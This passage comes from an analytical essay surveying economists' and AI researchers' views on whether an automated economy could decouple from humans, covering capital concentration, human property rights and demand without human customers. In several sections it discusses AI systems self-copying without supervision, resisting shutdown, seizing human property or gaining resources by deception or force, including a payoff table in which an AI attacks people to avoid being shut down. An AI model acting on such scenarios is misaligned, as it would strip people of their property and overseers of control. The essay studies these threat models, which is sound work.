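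Selective breeding can still produce dangerous animals, such as fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity. Those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but they still chose which plants and animals to breed.

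Boudry and Friederich concede that there is a danger if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. If the copies also varied, many generations of this competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist shutdown. Human error might let this happen, or somebody might set up such a contest on purpose. Even then, Boudry and Friederich suspect that very capable AI systems would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection.

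The comparison with breeding works best while people choose which AI systems to use. At an AI-run Marlow, an AI system would decide which other AI systems to buy, and it would pick whatever helped Marlow. Its choices still reflect human wishes if the owners pay attention. Otherwise, people gradually lose control over which systems spread, and by Boudry and Friederich's own test those systems have become feral, even though they never escaped. Their argument also doesn't answer Pueyo's, because his fast-growing firms could use completely docile AI.

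### Why would anyone automate consumption?

The essay *The Autofac Era* predicts that AI could take over nearly all mental work within about three years and nearly all physical work a year or two after that, while remaining a tool with no motives of its own. Many successful companies would each need only one to three people to steer them. Output might double every one to three years, but only people would have any use for it. The essay predicts that governments will pay everyone a basic income, because the economy would collapse without a large base of consumers.

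One reader asked why this was more plausible than Alexander's ascended economy, in which even the customers are companies. The essayist replied that nobody has a good reason to automate consumption, since consumption is why people do everything else. When part of an economy starts to serve only itself, people call it a bubble, and it eventually collapses. The essayist conceded that an economy that was one enormous bubble could perhaps sustain itself, but thought the small bubbles would probably burst before they could merge.

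Another reader thought that demand could come from a struggle for power. An AI system with its own ambitions, or an alliance of AI, money and political power, would always have a use for more factories and weapons, and would rather spend its next dollar on an arms race than on feeding someone who produces little. The essayist answered that tools have no such ambitions, and that the few people at the top would soon have every comfort and stop buying more. The point about ambitions holds only as long as AI systems remain tools. The claim that rich people would stop buying is doubtful, because they also compete for status, as a third reader pointed out, and that competition has no natural end. Machine demand could therefore grow without limit even if nobody decided to automate consumption.

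### Needing wages and obeying owners

A commenter called FlorianH thought *The Autofac Era* made a classic mistake. He argued that people who earn profits want to use them, so if the poor have no money, firms will make palaces, rockets and ski domes in the desert for the rich instead of cars and houses for everyone else. Money that the rich save pays for investment, which is also spending. The essayist replied that a few buyers could not justify the cost of rapid automation, and that billions of dispossessed people might attack the machines unless governments paid them. The threat of revolt may be a good reason to expect a basic income, but it has nothing to do with a shortage of customers. FlorianH is right that the economy need not collapse just because most people are poor, but it would take economic models to work out whether owners' spending could fully replace wages.

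The essay goes wrong by merging the claim that firms need people to have wages to spend with the claim that firms obey their human owners. On a hypothetical island of 1,000 people, ten people own every firm and AI does all the work, so nobody earns a wage. The island produces 100 units a year, of which the owners consume 30 and reinvest 70. The first claim is false there, since the firms don't need the other 990 people as customers, but the second is true because the firms do exactly what their owners tell them. All production serves the owners' wishes, and the other 990 people may starve. If all 1,000 people owned equal shares and still chose to consume 30 units and reinvest 70, each would consume 0.03 units a year without earning a wage.

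A firm can also depend on human buyers without answering to a human owner. If an AI owned Marlow and the firm sold batteries for ordinary cars, it would still need drivers with money to buy them.

The ownership argument therefore gives Marlow's teachers reason for confidence, but not the 400 people who used to work there. Unless those workers own shares, they depend on what the owners choose to give them and what the government can raise in taxes.

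## Would human property survive? Three positions

The ownership argument assumes that people will go on owning firms. Marlow's founding family can collect its $24 million a year only as long as the firm's AI manager pays it, or a court can make the manager pay. Economists who assume that people will keep their property find that a few families could end up with nearly all wealth. Other writers expect people to lose their property, either because AI-owned fortunes slowly outgrow theirs or because nobody enforces their claims any more. A third group thinks human property would be safer if AI systems held property too.

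### Hammers and hands

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In his account, only big shocks such as wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

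Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, has needed people to use it. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulate hammers, each new one earns less, while workers become scarcer relative to hammers and wages rise. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If every owner keeps digging new ones until water is plentiful, its price falls so far that the owners earn less in total than before.

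Economists measure how easily firms can swap labour for capital with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the standard model, if capital per worker grows by a factor of *k*, then:

new ratio of capital income to wages = old ratio × *k*^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose capital earns 40% of income and capital per worker doubles. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49%, and further doublings push it towards 100%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which strongly supports the view that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. This would also explain why capital's share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

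Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean an economy in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Such an economy would have no shortage of workers. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but robots would stay useful however many there were, so almost all income would go to the robots' owners.

### Who inherits the earth

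Once income comes from owning things, it becomes as unequal as ownership. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as a single person comes to hold everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| What the figure measures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
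| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public stocks | probably well over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, if everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return | about 0.95 |

They expect income to end up more unequal than wealth is now because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to a robot factory. The richest 1% own 54% of the public stocks that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1%.

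Inequality would settle at 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided large losses, saved equally and earned equal returns, but some people save more than others. While labour is scarce, heavy saving lowers returns and raises wages, which helps everyone else catch up. Full automation ends this effect, so the most patient savers pull further and further ahead.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time. Someone who stakes everything every time will eventually lose it all, while someone who stakes 1% will grow rich very slowly. The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which here is 20% of one's wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

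Large fortunes have often faded because heirs spent them while new founders and workers built up their own. Trammell and Patel expect less of this turnover once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that investors own and pass on to their children. A family that spent its inheritance could then never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect families to set up trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, which would make the largest fortunes last even longer.

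In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are sceptical that whoever gets rich first stays rich. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and that owners who hoard a resource encourage others to invent substitutes. But an owner who sells an oil field at a fair price is no poorer. The invention of substitutes is a better reason to expect turnover, but if investors also owned the AI inventors, it would change only which investors are rich.

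Trammell and Patel take no position on whether property rights would survive. They work out what follows from Piketty's model if AI makes capital the driver of growth, and they leave out many other changes AI might bring.

### Would wages really dwindle to nothing?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but thinks Trammell and Patel jump from a rising share to a share of 100%. He sees only two ways to get there. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, so that no task anywhere is left in which people have an advantage. Or capital could grow forever relative to labour, which requires that however many machines already exist:

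return on the next machine > depreciation + what savers demand for waiting

Albrecht thinks this requirement is hard to meet, because fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% for waiting, every new machine must earn more than 33% a year. If returns fell below that, perhaps because land ran short, accumulation would stop and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

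Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not get capital's share to 100%. The faster machines can build more machines, the easier the 33% hurdle would be to clear. A robot factory that could copy itself within a year would clear it easily, at least until it ran short of something it couldn't copy. Even if capital's share stopped at 80%, workers would get only a fifth of all income, and who owns the capital would matter far more than it does now. Albrecht treats inequality as a split between workers and owners, which he calls a big assumption, so his model can't test Trammell and Patel's claim that a few owners would outgrow the rest.

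He also objects to their remedy, a global tax on capital. While workers still matter, such a tax would lead savers to build fewer machines, and part of the cost would come out of wages.

### Can ordinary savers buy in?

If owners will receive nearly everything, an obvious response is to become an owner. A nurse can buy shares in the companies that build AI and hope that dividends will replace wages.

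Ordinary workers, such as nurses, cannot buy many of the best investments. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, models a household that can buy public AI stocks but not founders' stakes, shares in private companies or shares in companies that don't exist yet. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and Chen warns in a preface that its result on when households would block AI development is incorrect as written.

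The paper's main result concerns stock prices. In its basic example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). AI stocks do well in that event, so people pay extra for them as a kind of insurance. If such a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and no risk of causing human extinction, AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times. This insurance is therefore expensive, and it covers only part of the loss. The model assumes that the household's share halves whatever stocks it holds, so it can't show how well a particular saver would do by buying early.

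Today, someone without money can get rich through talent. Investors compete to fund gifted founders because talent is hard to find, judge and motivate with money alone. Rudolf Laine, who has written about capital after labour loses its value, points out that AI talent could be copied. Anyone who could pay for enough computing power would get the same star researcher. Money would buy results more reliably than it does now, and people without money would lose their usual way of earning it.

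Scott Alexander, who also wrote *Ascended Economy?*, replied to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on Astral Codex Ten. He considers the hope that very well-aligned AI systems would level out such inequalities on their own. He isn't optimistic, because AI companies would first have to tell the systems to follow their own moral judgement instead of company orders.

### Losing everything without a theft

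Beren Millidge (2024), an AI researcher, expects humans' share of capital to shrink even if they begin with all of it and nobody ever steals any. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began, yet lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

One reason is that the valuable kinds of capital change over time. Land gave way to factories and railways, and today's shares and buildings may give way to things nobody can yet name. In principle an investor can adapt by owning a little of everything, but most growth tends to happen in new firms. No fund can buy into all of them, and some hardly need investors. Suppose an AI-owned chip designer starts with a small loan and expands using its own earnings. If it never sells shares, the pension fund for Marlow's teachers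 can never own part of it.

Even people who manage to invest rarely capture all the gains. A medieval landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge a tenant nearly all of it. A landlord renting to a factory owner knew much less about what the factory would earn, so the factory owner kept the difference. People who lent money or land to AI-owned firms would be in a position similar to that of the factory owner's landlord, because the firms would understand their own prospects far better than they did. Millidge adds that shareholders have little control over managers even now and would have less over managers who think faster and know more.

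Small losses of this kind add up. If 1% of the gains leaks to AI systems in each round of growth, and they reinvest it as successfully as people do, Millidge expects the human share to shrink geometrically:

human share after *n* rounds = 0.99ⁿ

On this simple reading, people would own half of everything after about 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks the true leak would be much larger, because he estimates that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. Faster growth would make each round shorter.

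But the aristocrats' losses went to industrialists, who were also people. Likewise, if people continue to own AI systems, whatever one investor fails to capture goes to another, and the human share doesn't fall. Millidge's argument therefore holds only if AI systems can keep what they earn, in law or in practice. He recognises this, and wants humanity to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He also sees little direct economic incentive to create such populations, and thinks they would more likely result from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

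He also doesn't predict poverty. People might live in extraordinary comfort while their share of wealth approached zero, just as an aristocrat's descendants may live better than their ancestors did in the castle. The danger to human survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed and whether they sought the same resources.

### A record that somebody has to enforce

Millidge assumes that courts and registries keep working. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks economists take too much for granted here. Owning a share usually means having an entry in a database kept by a company or a state. The entry has value because a government can notice when someone ignores it and is able and willing to use force on the owner's behalf. Assuming secure property in a model therefore means assuming a great deal about who governs, which AI might change.

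Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some hold over governments because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and AI may give more people the means to do serious damage. Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that biological weapons mostly endanger people, so a state that runs on machines has less to fear from them. He added that if the threat did work, people who could move about freely would be a liability, and a state might prefer a smaller population that it could guard more easily. He expects people to lose their economic value, their military value and their place in government at about the same time.

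In his reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it basic maths. His main complaint is that they leave other premises unstated, including that people can still survive and thrive, that they remain the main owners of capital, that they can make sensible investment decisions when machines outthink them, and that everyone respects their property at any scale, up to whole galaxies. He also finds it odd to rely on secure property in an essay that calls for heavy taxes on wealth.

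Mowshowitz thinks AI systems end up in charge whether or not the law lets them own capital. If it does, they will earn the best returns and eventually have nearly all of the capital. If it doesn't, he argues, they will find it hard to do business and the property system will stop working properly. This second argument is weaker than the first, because companies already own things and sign contracts, so an AI system could trade through a company that people own. A ban on AI ownership would then not stop trade, though the owners might still lose practical control.

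If property did last and people stayed in control, he would not much mind the inequality. He would happily take a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if someone else owned a galaxy. One reader replied that he sounded like a man whose galactic neighbours were about to kill him.

Trammell has since taken up enforcement in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026). The paper uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI and robotics advanced enough to take over most work. It considers control as well as ownership, and imagines an extreme case in which each citizen gets a switch that can turn off some valuable equipment. Citizens with such a switch would rely less on courts for enforcement.

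Trammell and Ho also think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, above all the elderly. Such support can last if the powerful punish one another for breaking the rules, as taxpayers do today when they fund the courts that pursue tax cheats. Trammell and Ho admit that a shock could upset such an arrangement. But the elderly vote and have working relatives, so their pensions are limited evidence about a world where nobody's labour is needed.

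### Giving AI systems something to lose

Powerful AI systems might decide to protect human property for their own reasons. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that, to live peacefully with robots, people need shared laws more than shared values. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) to try to show how this could work. They would give advanced AI systems the same rights corporations have to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages.

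They begin with current law, under which a company owns its AI system and may shut it down or reprogram it whenever a better one comes along. A system with its own goals would want to prevent that, and people who knew this would want to act first. The payoffs in the table are invented. The first number in each pair is the payoff to people, and the second is the payoff to the AI system.

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
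|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both get a payoff of 1 when they could have had 3. Threatening the AI system with punishment won't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack won't help either, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue.

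Courts can enforce small deals, though. People might sell an AI system computing power in return for a cancer drug, and then make thousands more deals like it. Suppose this trade makes peace worth 5 more to each side, so that each gets 8. Attacking a peaceful partner yields only 4, so a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it would get 1 instead of 0, so trade doesn't guarantee peace.

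People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will for longer than most people think, because of comparative advantage. An AI system that earns $1,000 an hour designing chips might pay a person $20 an hour to repair its building, even if it could do the repairs better, because doing them itself would take time away from chip design. But if the system can run another copy of itself on a robot for $2 an hour, it doesn't need to hire the person.

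Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, defends a version that does not require people to be useful. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he imagines people living entirely on income from land and company shares, including shares in companies that make AI, but no longer owning the AI systems themselves. Those systems would earn wages and hold property, so they too would depend on property being secure.

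Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They could change the constitution to allow it. One deterrent is that people in every other state would wonder whether theirs was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. Assadi notes that industrial output in Russia fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories.

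Matthew Barnett, in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, also hopes for a peaceful change in which AI systems come to share power with people without stealing their wealth. He borrows Millidge's example of the aristocrats, which Millidge offers as a warning about lost control, to illustrate how an old ruling class can peacefully give up its monopoly on power.

### A property system without people in it

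AI systems could respect one another's property while taking everything that belongs to people. Mowshowitz expects them to do this if people don't lose their wealth quickly enough by other means, because powerful groups have often taken the property of weaker ones while keeping their own secure.

Filan raised a similar objection with Assadi. Alaskans do useful work and would fight back, and people in other states can easily imagine being in their place. None of this is true of people who produce nothing in an economy of far more capable machines. AI systems could cut out whoever is useless and keep trading with everyone else. The Russian example doesn't settle the matter, because the Bolsheviks took land and factories from an economy that depended on human effort.

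Assadi answered that AI systems that are useful today will become obsolete too. Suppose there are three generations of AI systems and the oldest can still do some jobs. It can foresee that newer systems will eventually replace it, leaving it with only its savings. A rule that let useful systems take property from anyone no longer useful would threaten those savings, so the oldest system has reason to defend people's property. Assadi noted that engineers might remove the fear of obsolescence by continually upgrading old systems, but asked why they couldn't then upgrade people too. Filan replied that AI systems may be easier to upgrade, because engineers can record their training data and inspect their artificial neurons.

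Much depends on which rule the AI systems think they would set by robbing humans. A rule that anyone no longer useful may be robbed should worry every system that expects to become obsolete, but a rule that only humans may be robbed need not worry any of them. Assadi's argument is more convincing if human and AI property are hard to separate, for instance because people and AI systems hold shares in the same companies and seizing some of those shares would cause panic across the market. People's property might also be safer if they own little. AI systems that could gain only another 2% of the world's wealth by robbing people would have less reason to risk a panic, unless that 2% included land they badly wanted.

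### What each position predicts

If Trammell and Patel's conditions hold, people as a group keep almost all wealth, but the families that are richest when labour loses its value remain the richest, and outsiders no longer join them. If people kept becoming self-made billionaires long after full automation, that would be evidence against Trammell and Patel's argument.

Millidge predicts that total human wealth will grow more slowly than the economy, even while courts enforce property rights. Early evidence of this would be a growing pool of assets with no human beneficiary. If what Kulveit and Mowshowitz fear happened instead, people might still hold most of the shares on paper, but the dividends would stop, or a government would decline to act when an AI-run firm ignored its owners.

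Assadi's view is compatible with a falling human share. It differs from the other positions in predicting that people will keep their remaining property after they stop being useful, and that this property will be safest where AI systems also own a lot. Assadi and Millidge would therefore give opposite advice to a government deciding whether AI systems may own shares. Assadi thinks ownership would give AI systems a reason to leave people's property alone, while Millidge thinks AI systems that can support themselves are how people would lose control.

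## Can an economy run without human customers?

Even if AI systems came to own most firms, those firms would still need customers. A common objection to the competition argument is that people who had lost their wages couldn't buy anything, so the firms would close. *The Autofac Era* predicts a basic income partly for this reason. If the objection is right, an economy that stopped paying people would collapse before it could decouple from them.

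### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, answered this objection in books published in 1901 and 1905. He argued that when a machine replaces a worker, demand for the worker's food and clothes falls but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil rises, so total sales need not fall.

Tugan-Baranovsky took this to an extreme in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. Machines replace every worker except one, who keeps all the machines running and makes consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists prefer to save, they order fewer consumer goods, and the coal and iron go into producing more coal and iron until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense, but he thought it was true. His one condition was that industries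 grow in proportion, so that the iron works don't outgrow the coal mines.

The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, asked for whose sake anyone would expand production in this way. She argued that it can't be for the capitalists' enjoyment, since they don't reinvest what they consume, and that employers don't expand in order to feed more workers. That leaves capitalists who build machines in order to build more machines, which she called a "merry-go-round in thin air". She also complained that Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a table of sums copied from Marx with different numbers.

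Luxemburg also had an arithmetical objection. She reworked Marx's table so that firms used more machinery per worker each year. The surplus of unsold consumer goods then grew from 16 in the second year to 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth, with an equal shortage of machinery each year. But firms in her table cannot move their investment from consumer goods to machinery. If they could, the surplus would shrink.

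Karl Kautsky, another Marxist whom Luxemburg quotes, had a simpler explanation for the growth of heavy industry. Hundreds of firms now helped to make a single shirt, by growing cotton, rolling rails or building the locomotives that carried the cotton to port. Their sales to one another could grow quickly even though they were all still helping to make shirts. Bukharin, who disagreed with Luxemburg about much else, thought the same. He argued that if the coal and iron eventually helped to make consumer goods, automation would produce more of them than the capitalists could ever consume, and if not, the last worker might as well do nothing.

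Kautsky and Bukharin were probably right about the economy of their own time. But an economy can keep running even if it is pointless. Luxemburg asked for whose sake it runs, which is a question about motives and doesn't show that the coal mine would run out of customers.

### Ten per cent a year and no consumers

In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann built a model of growth in which all output can return to production as input. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. It contains only processes that turn some goods into others. Workers enter the model through their food and other necessities, which von Neumann treated as inputs to production, like coal for a furnace. He assumed that owners reinvest everything beyond these necessities.

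Suppose an economy uses up 100 machines and 100 units of power in a year to produce 110 of each. Two AI-owned firms each start with 50 machines and 50 units of power. One makes 110 machines, and the other generates 110 units of power. The machine maker keeps 55 machines, sells the other 55 to the power company at $1 each, and spends the $55 on 55 units of power. Both firms now have 55 machines and 55 units of power, 10% more than they started with.

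The two firms can do the same again next year. All the output is sold, neither firm runs out of money, and no person has bought anything. After ten years they would have about 259 machines between them, and after fifty years about 11,700. In national accounts, household consumption would be zero and all net output would be investment.

Human consumers would slow this economy down. If people owned both firms, they could take some of the extra ten machines and ten units of power for their homes. HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, a reference page on the model, gives the rule for this case:

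growth rate = profit rate × share of profits that owners save

With a profit rate of 10%, the economy grows by 6% if owners consume 40% of their profits and reinvest the rest. If they consume all their profits, the economy stays the same size and they receive ten machines and ten units of power every year. The owners take this output from the economy, which would run even if they consumed nothing.

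Von Neumann's model depends heavily on its assumptions about resources and investment. He assumed that doubling every input doubles output and that natural resources can expand without limit. But real machines need land and ore, which other machines can't make, and AI-run firms may have to outbid people for them. He also assumed that whatever people don't consume goes back into production, so the model leaves out the decision to invest and the possibility that investors lose confidence.

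### People and machines in one equation

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Anton Korinek (2018) imagines a visitor from another galaxy observing the Earth. The visitor would see people and machines interacting constantly, and might wonder whether people control the little black boxes they carry or the boxes control them.

Economists normally describe the two in different words. People consume and supply labour, while machines absorb investment and supply the services of capital. Korinek uses the same words for both. In his model, people and machines are entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and that supply work in return. Output depends on human work, machine work and something nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. Whatever the economy produces, one group or the other absorbs it:

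human absorption + machine absorption = output

Suppose an economy's output is 100. People might use 70 of it as food, housing and holidays, and machines might use the other 30 as chips, repairs and electricity. Output would still equal total use if people used none of it and machines used all 100.

Korinek defines an *absorption frontier* as the set of all combinations of human and machine numbers that the economy could sustain in a steady state. Its shape depends on how productive machines are. For example, a farm tractor's fuel and upkeep might cost as much as 10 tonnes of grain a year. If the tractor adds only 8 tonnes to the harvest, every extra tractor leaves less food for people. If it adds 30 tonnes, the farm can support more tractors and more people. Korinek calls machines of the second kind symbiotic for humans.

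An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls its resources. AI systems could gain resources within the property system by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also gain them outside it by outwitting people or using force. Korinek gives computer viruses as an example of getting resources without a market.

Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible, refuting the claim that an economy without human customers is impossible in principle. For such an economy to last, machines must be able to maintain and replace themselves without any human work. Korinek's general set-up allows for such machines, but it doesn't show that anybody can build them.

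Korinek also points out that the prices of the things machines need could fall faster than the prices of the things people need. Suppose that in one year total spending rises by 10%, while a typical bundle of chips and electricity gets 20% cheaper and food and housing cost 5% more. The economy has grown by 37.5% if spending is adjusted for the price of chips and electricity (1.10 ÷ 0.80), but by less than 5% if it is adjusted for the price of food and housing (1.10 ÷ 1.05).

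### When workers stop mattering

Korinek shows that machines could absorb everything an economy produces. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to workers if computing power kept growing and computers could do every job given enough of it.

He divides work into two types. Growth can't continue indefinitely without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. It can continue without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. If all work is of this type, output becomes a simple sum:

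output = *A* × (computing power + computing power needed to replace human workers)

Here *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. People still earn wages, because employing them frees up computing power for something else. But their wages can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all human workers. Labour earns half of all income if the economy has another 100 units, but only 1% if it has another 9,900, even though wages are the same in both cases. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, and that they might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Labour's share of income would approach zero long before then.

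Workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before. In his proof, Restrepo imagines some of them moving to a zone without AI and producing things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy their wages outside can't be lower. He admits that this argument fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would need land and energy that the AI economy also uses. Even then, he argues, people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, as long as people own those resources.

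Restrepo ends by observing that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas after full automation "we would not be missed". He means that we would not be missed as workers. He lists feeding and sheltering people among the likely bottlenecks, so his economy still produces for them. People could matter a great deal as owners and customers even if the economy had no use for their labour.

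*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers an economy in which AI systems can own capital, and treats that capital like capital owned by foreigners. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 30 goes to foreign investors and 70 to residents. If foreign-owned factories expand until the country produces 1,000, residents may still receive only 70. Their income is the same whether the other 930 goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

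If AI systems respect human property, Growiec and colleagues expect a dual economy in which people and AI systems build up capital side by side. The human economy needn't shrink, but its share of the total would gradually fall towards zero because the AI economy would grow faster. Inequality among people might even fall, because the human economy would be relatively stagnant and the biggest gains would go to AI systems. They also describe a harsher outcome, in which the two economies conflict over energy, land or minerals and the AI systems take all the capital. The AI systems would then decide how much income people received, and it could be nothing.

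The comparison with foreigners leaves out what owners do with their profits. Foreign investors usually want to spend theirs eventually, and their spending gives work to someone. It is less clear what an AI owner would do.

### Can an AI system be a consumer?

National accounts have no category for consumption by an AI. Suppose an AI system owned Marlow and spent $1 million of the company's money generating patterns that had no business use and that nobody would ever look at. Statisticians would probably still record the cost as an intermediate input or an investment.

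An economist might reasonably call those patterns consumption, because they are ends in themselves for the system and do nothing to increase future output. Electricity for designing batteries is an input, because it helps Marlow produce more. The distinction is unclear for people too. A builder's lunch is a pleasure, but it also gets the builder through the afternoon, and von Neumann counted such lunches as inputs.

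Korinek avoids the problem by speaking of absorption, which he says requires neither consciousness nor a soul. That explains who buys the output, but not whether anyone benefits from it. An economy without human customers would have decoupled from people, but it might still serve somebody if AI systems had experiences that mattered morally, and Luxemburg's question would then have an answer. If they had no such experiences, the loop would be as pointless as she thought.

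### The layoff trap

Some economic models published in 2026 show demand falling as automation spreads. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an industry in which firms keep replacing their workers even though they know they will lose customers as a result.

The trap arises because each firm shares the sales lost through its layoffs with its competitors. Suppose ten equal firms pay each worker $100 a day, and an AI system can do the same job for $60. Workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs replace only a quarter of their lost income, so each layoff costs the industry $60 a day in sales (80% of $75). The firm that makes the layoff saves $40 but loses only a tenth of those sales, or $6, so it gains $34 a day whatever its rivals do. If automation involves no other costs, all ten firms therefore replace all their workers,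 and each loses $60 in sales for every $40 it saves.

A firm with no competitors would bear the whole $60 and keep its workers. More competition makes the trap worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage. Promising to hold back doesn't help, since each firm gains by breaking its promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, but say job losses have not yet reached the necessary scale.

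The fall in demand depends on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. In the basic version of the model, the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption later in the paper. If owners spend half their profits there, $20 of each $40 saving comes back in the first round, so the gap left by each layoff shrinks from $60 to $40. This reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it. The rule for ending it is:

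share of profits that owners spend in the industry ≥ lost sales per job ÷ saving per job

In the example, owners would have to spend 150% of their profits (60 ÷ 40), which is impossible. If the AI system cost $20, the firm would save $80 per job, and owners would have to spend only 75%.

Even if the owners spent every dollar they saved, they couldn't fill the gap in the first case, because the $60 that firms pay for the AI system also leaves the industry. That money stays in the economy, though, because it goes to a supplier, which may spend it on chips, power and new buildings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the danger, since laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry. Those workers do buy less, but money from owners and AI suppliers reaches other industries too, and it could offset some or all of the loss.

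In the basic model, each firm produces the same amount before and after automation. Prices fall until everything sells, so people who still have money can buy more with it. This is bad for workers and can be bad for owners, but production continues.

### Savings that nobody invests

Xupeng Chen (2026) examines the whole US economy in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, and describes the paper as a stress test, not a forecast. Chen assumes that people spend a larger share of labour income than of capital income. Suppose output is 100, and people spend 80% of labour income and 20% of capital income. If 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital, total consumption is 56. If automation cuts labour's share to 20, consumption falls to 32, even though output is still 100.

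Firms that sell less than they expected may respond by automating faster, which cuts wages and sales again. Chen doesn't think this spiral is inevitable. New kinds of work could absorb the people who lose their jobs, or labour's share of income could settle at a lower level. Labour income falls towards zero only if AI improves too quickly for these adjustments to keep up and governments don't intervene.

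Consumption has fallen by 24 in this example, but consumption is only one part of demand. If owners used their extra savings to buy 24 more machines, total spending would be the same and the spiral would never start. If they left the money in the bank and nobody borrowed it to build anything, sales would fall. Von Neumann ruled out the second case by assuming that all savings become new inputs. Chen's spiral can start only if investment and government spending don't fill the whole gap.

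That could happen during a rapid wave of layoffs, when few people might want to invest. Chen notes that American lenders hold about $13 trillion in home loans, priced on the assumption that office workers' incomes are stable. So a slump on the way to an automated economy seems quite possible. But it would happen because savings were not turned into spending, and nothing in Chen's model shows that only human shoppers could fix it.

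### Who orders the next machine?

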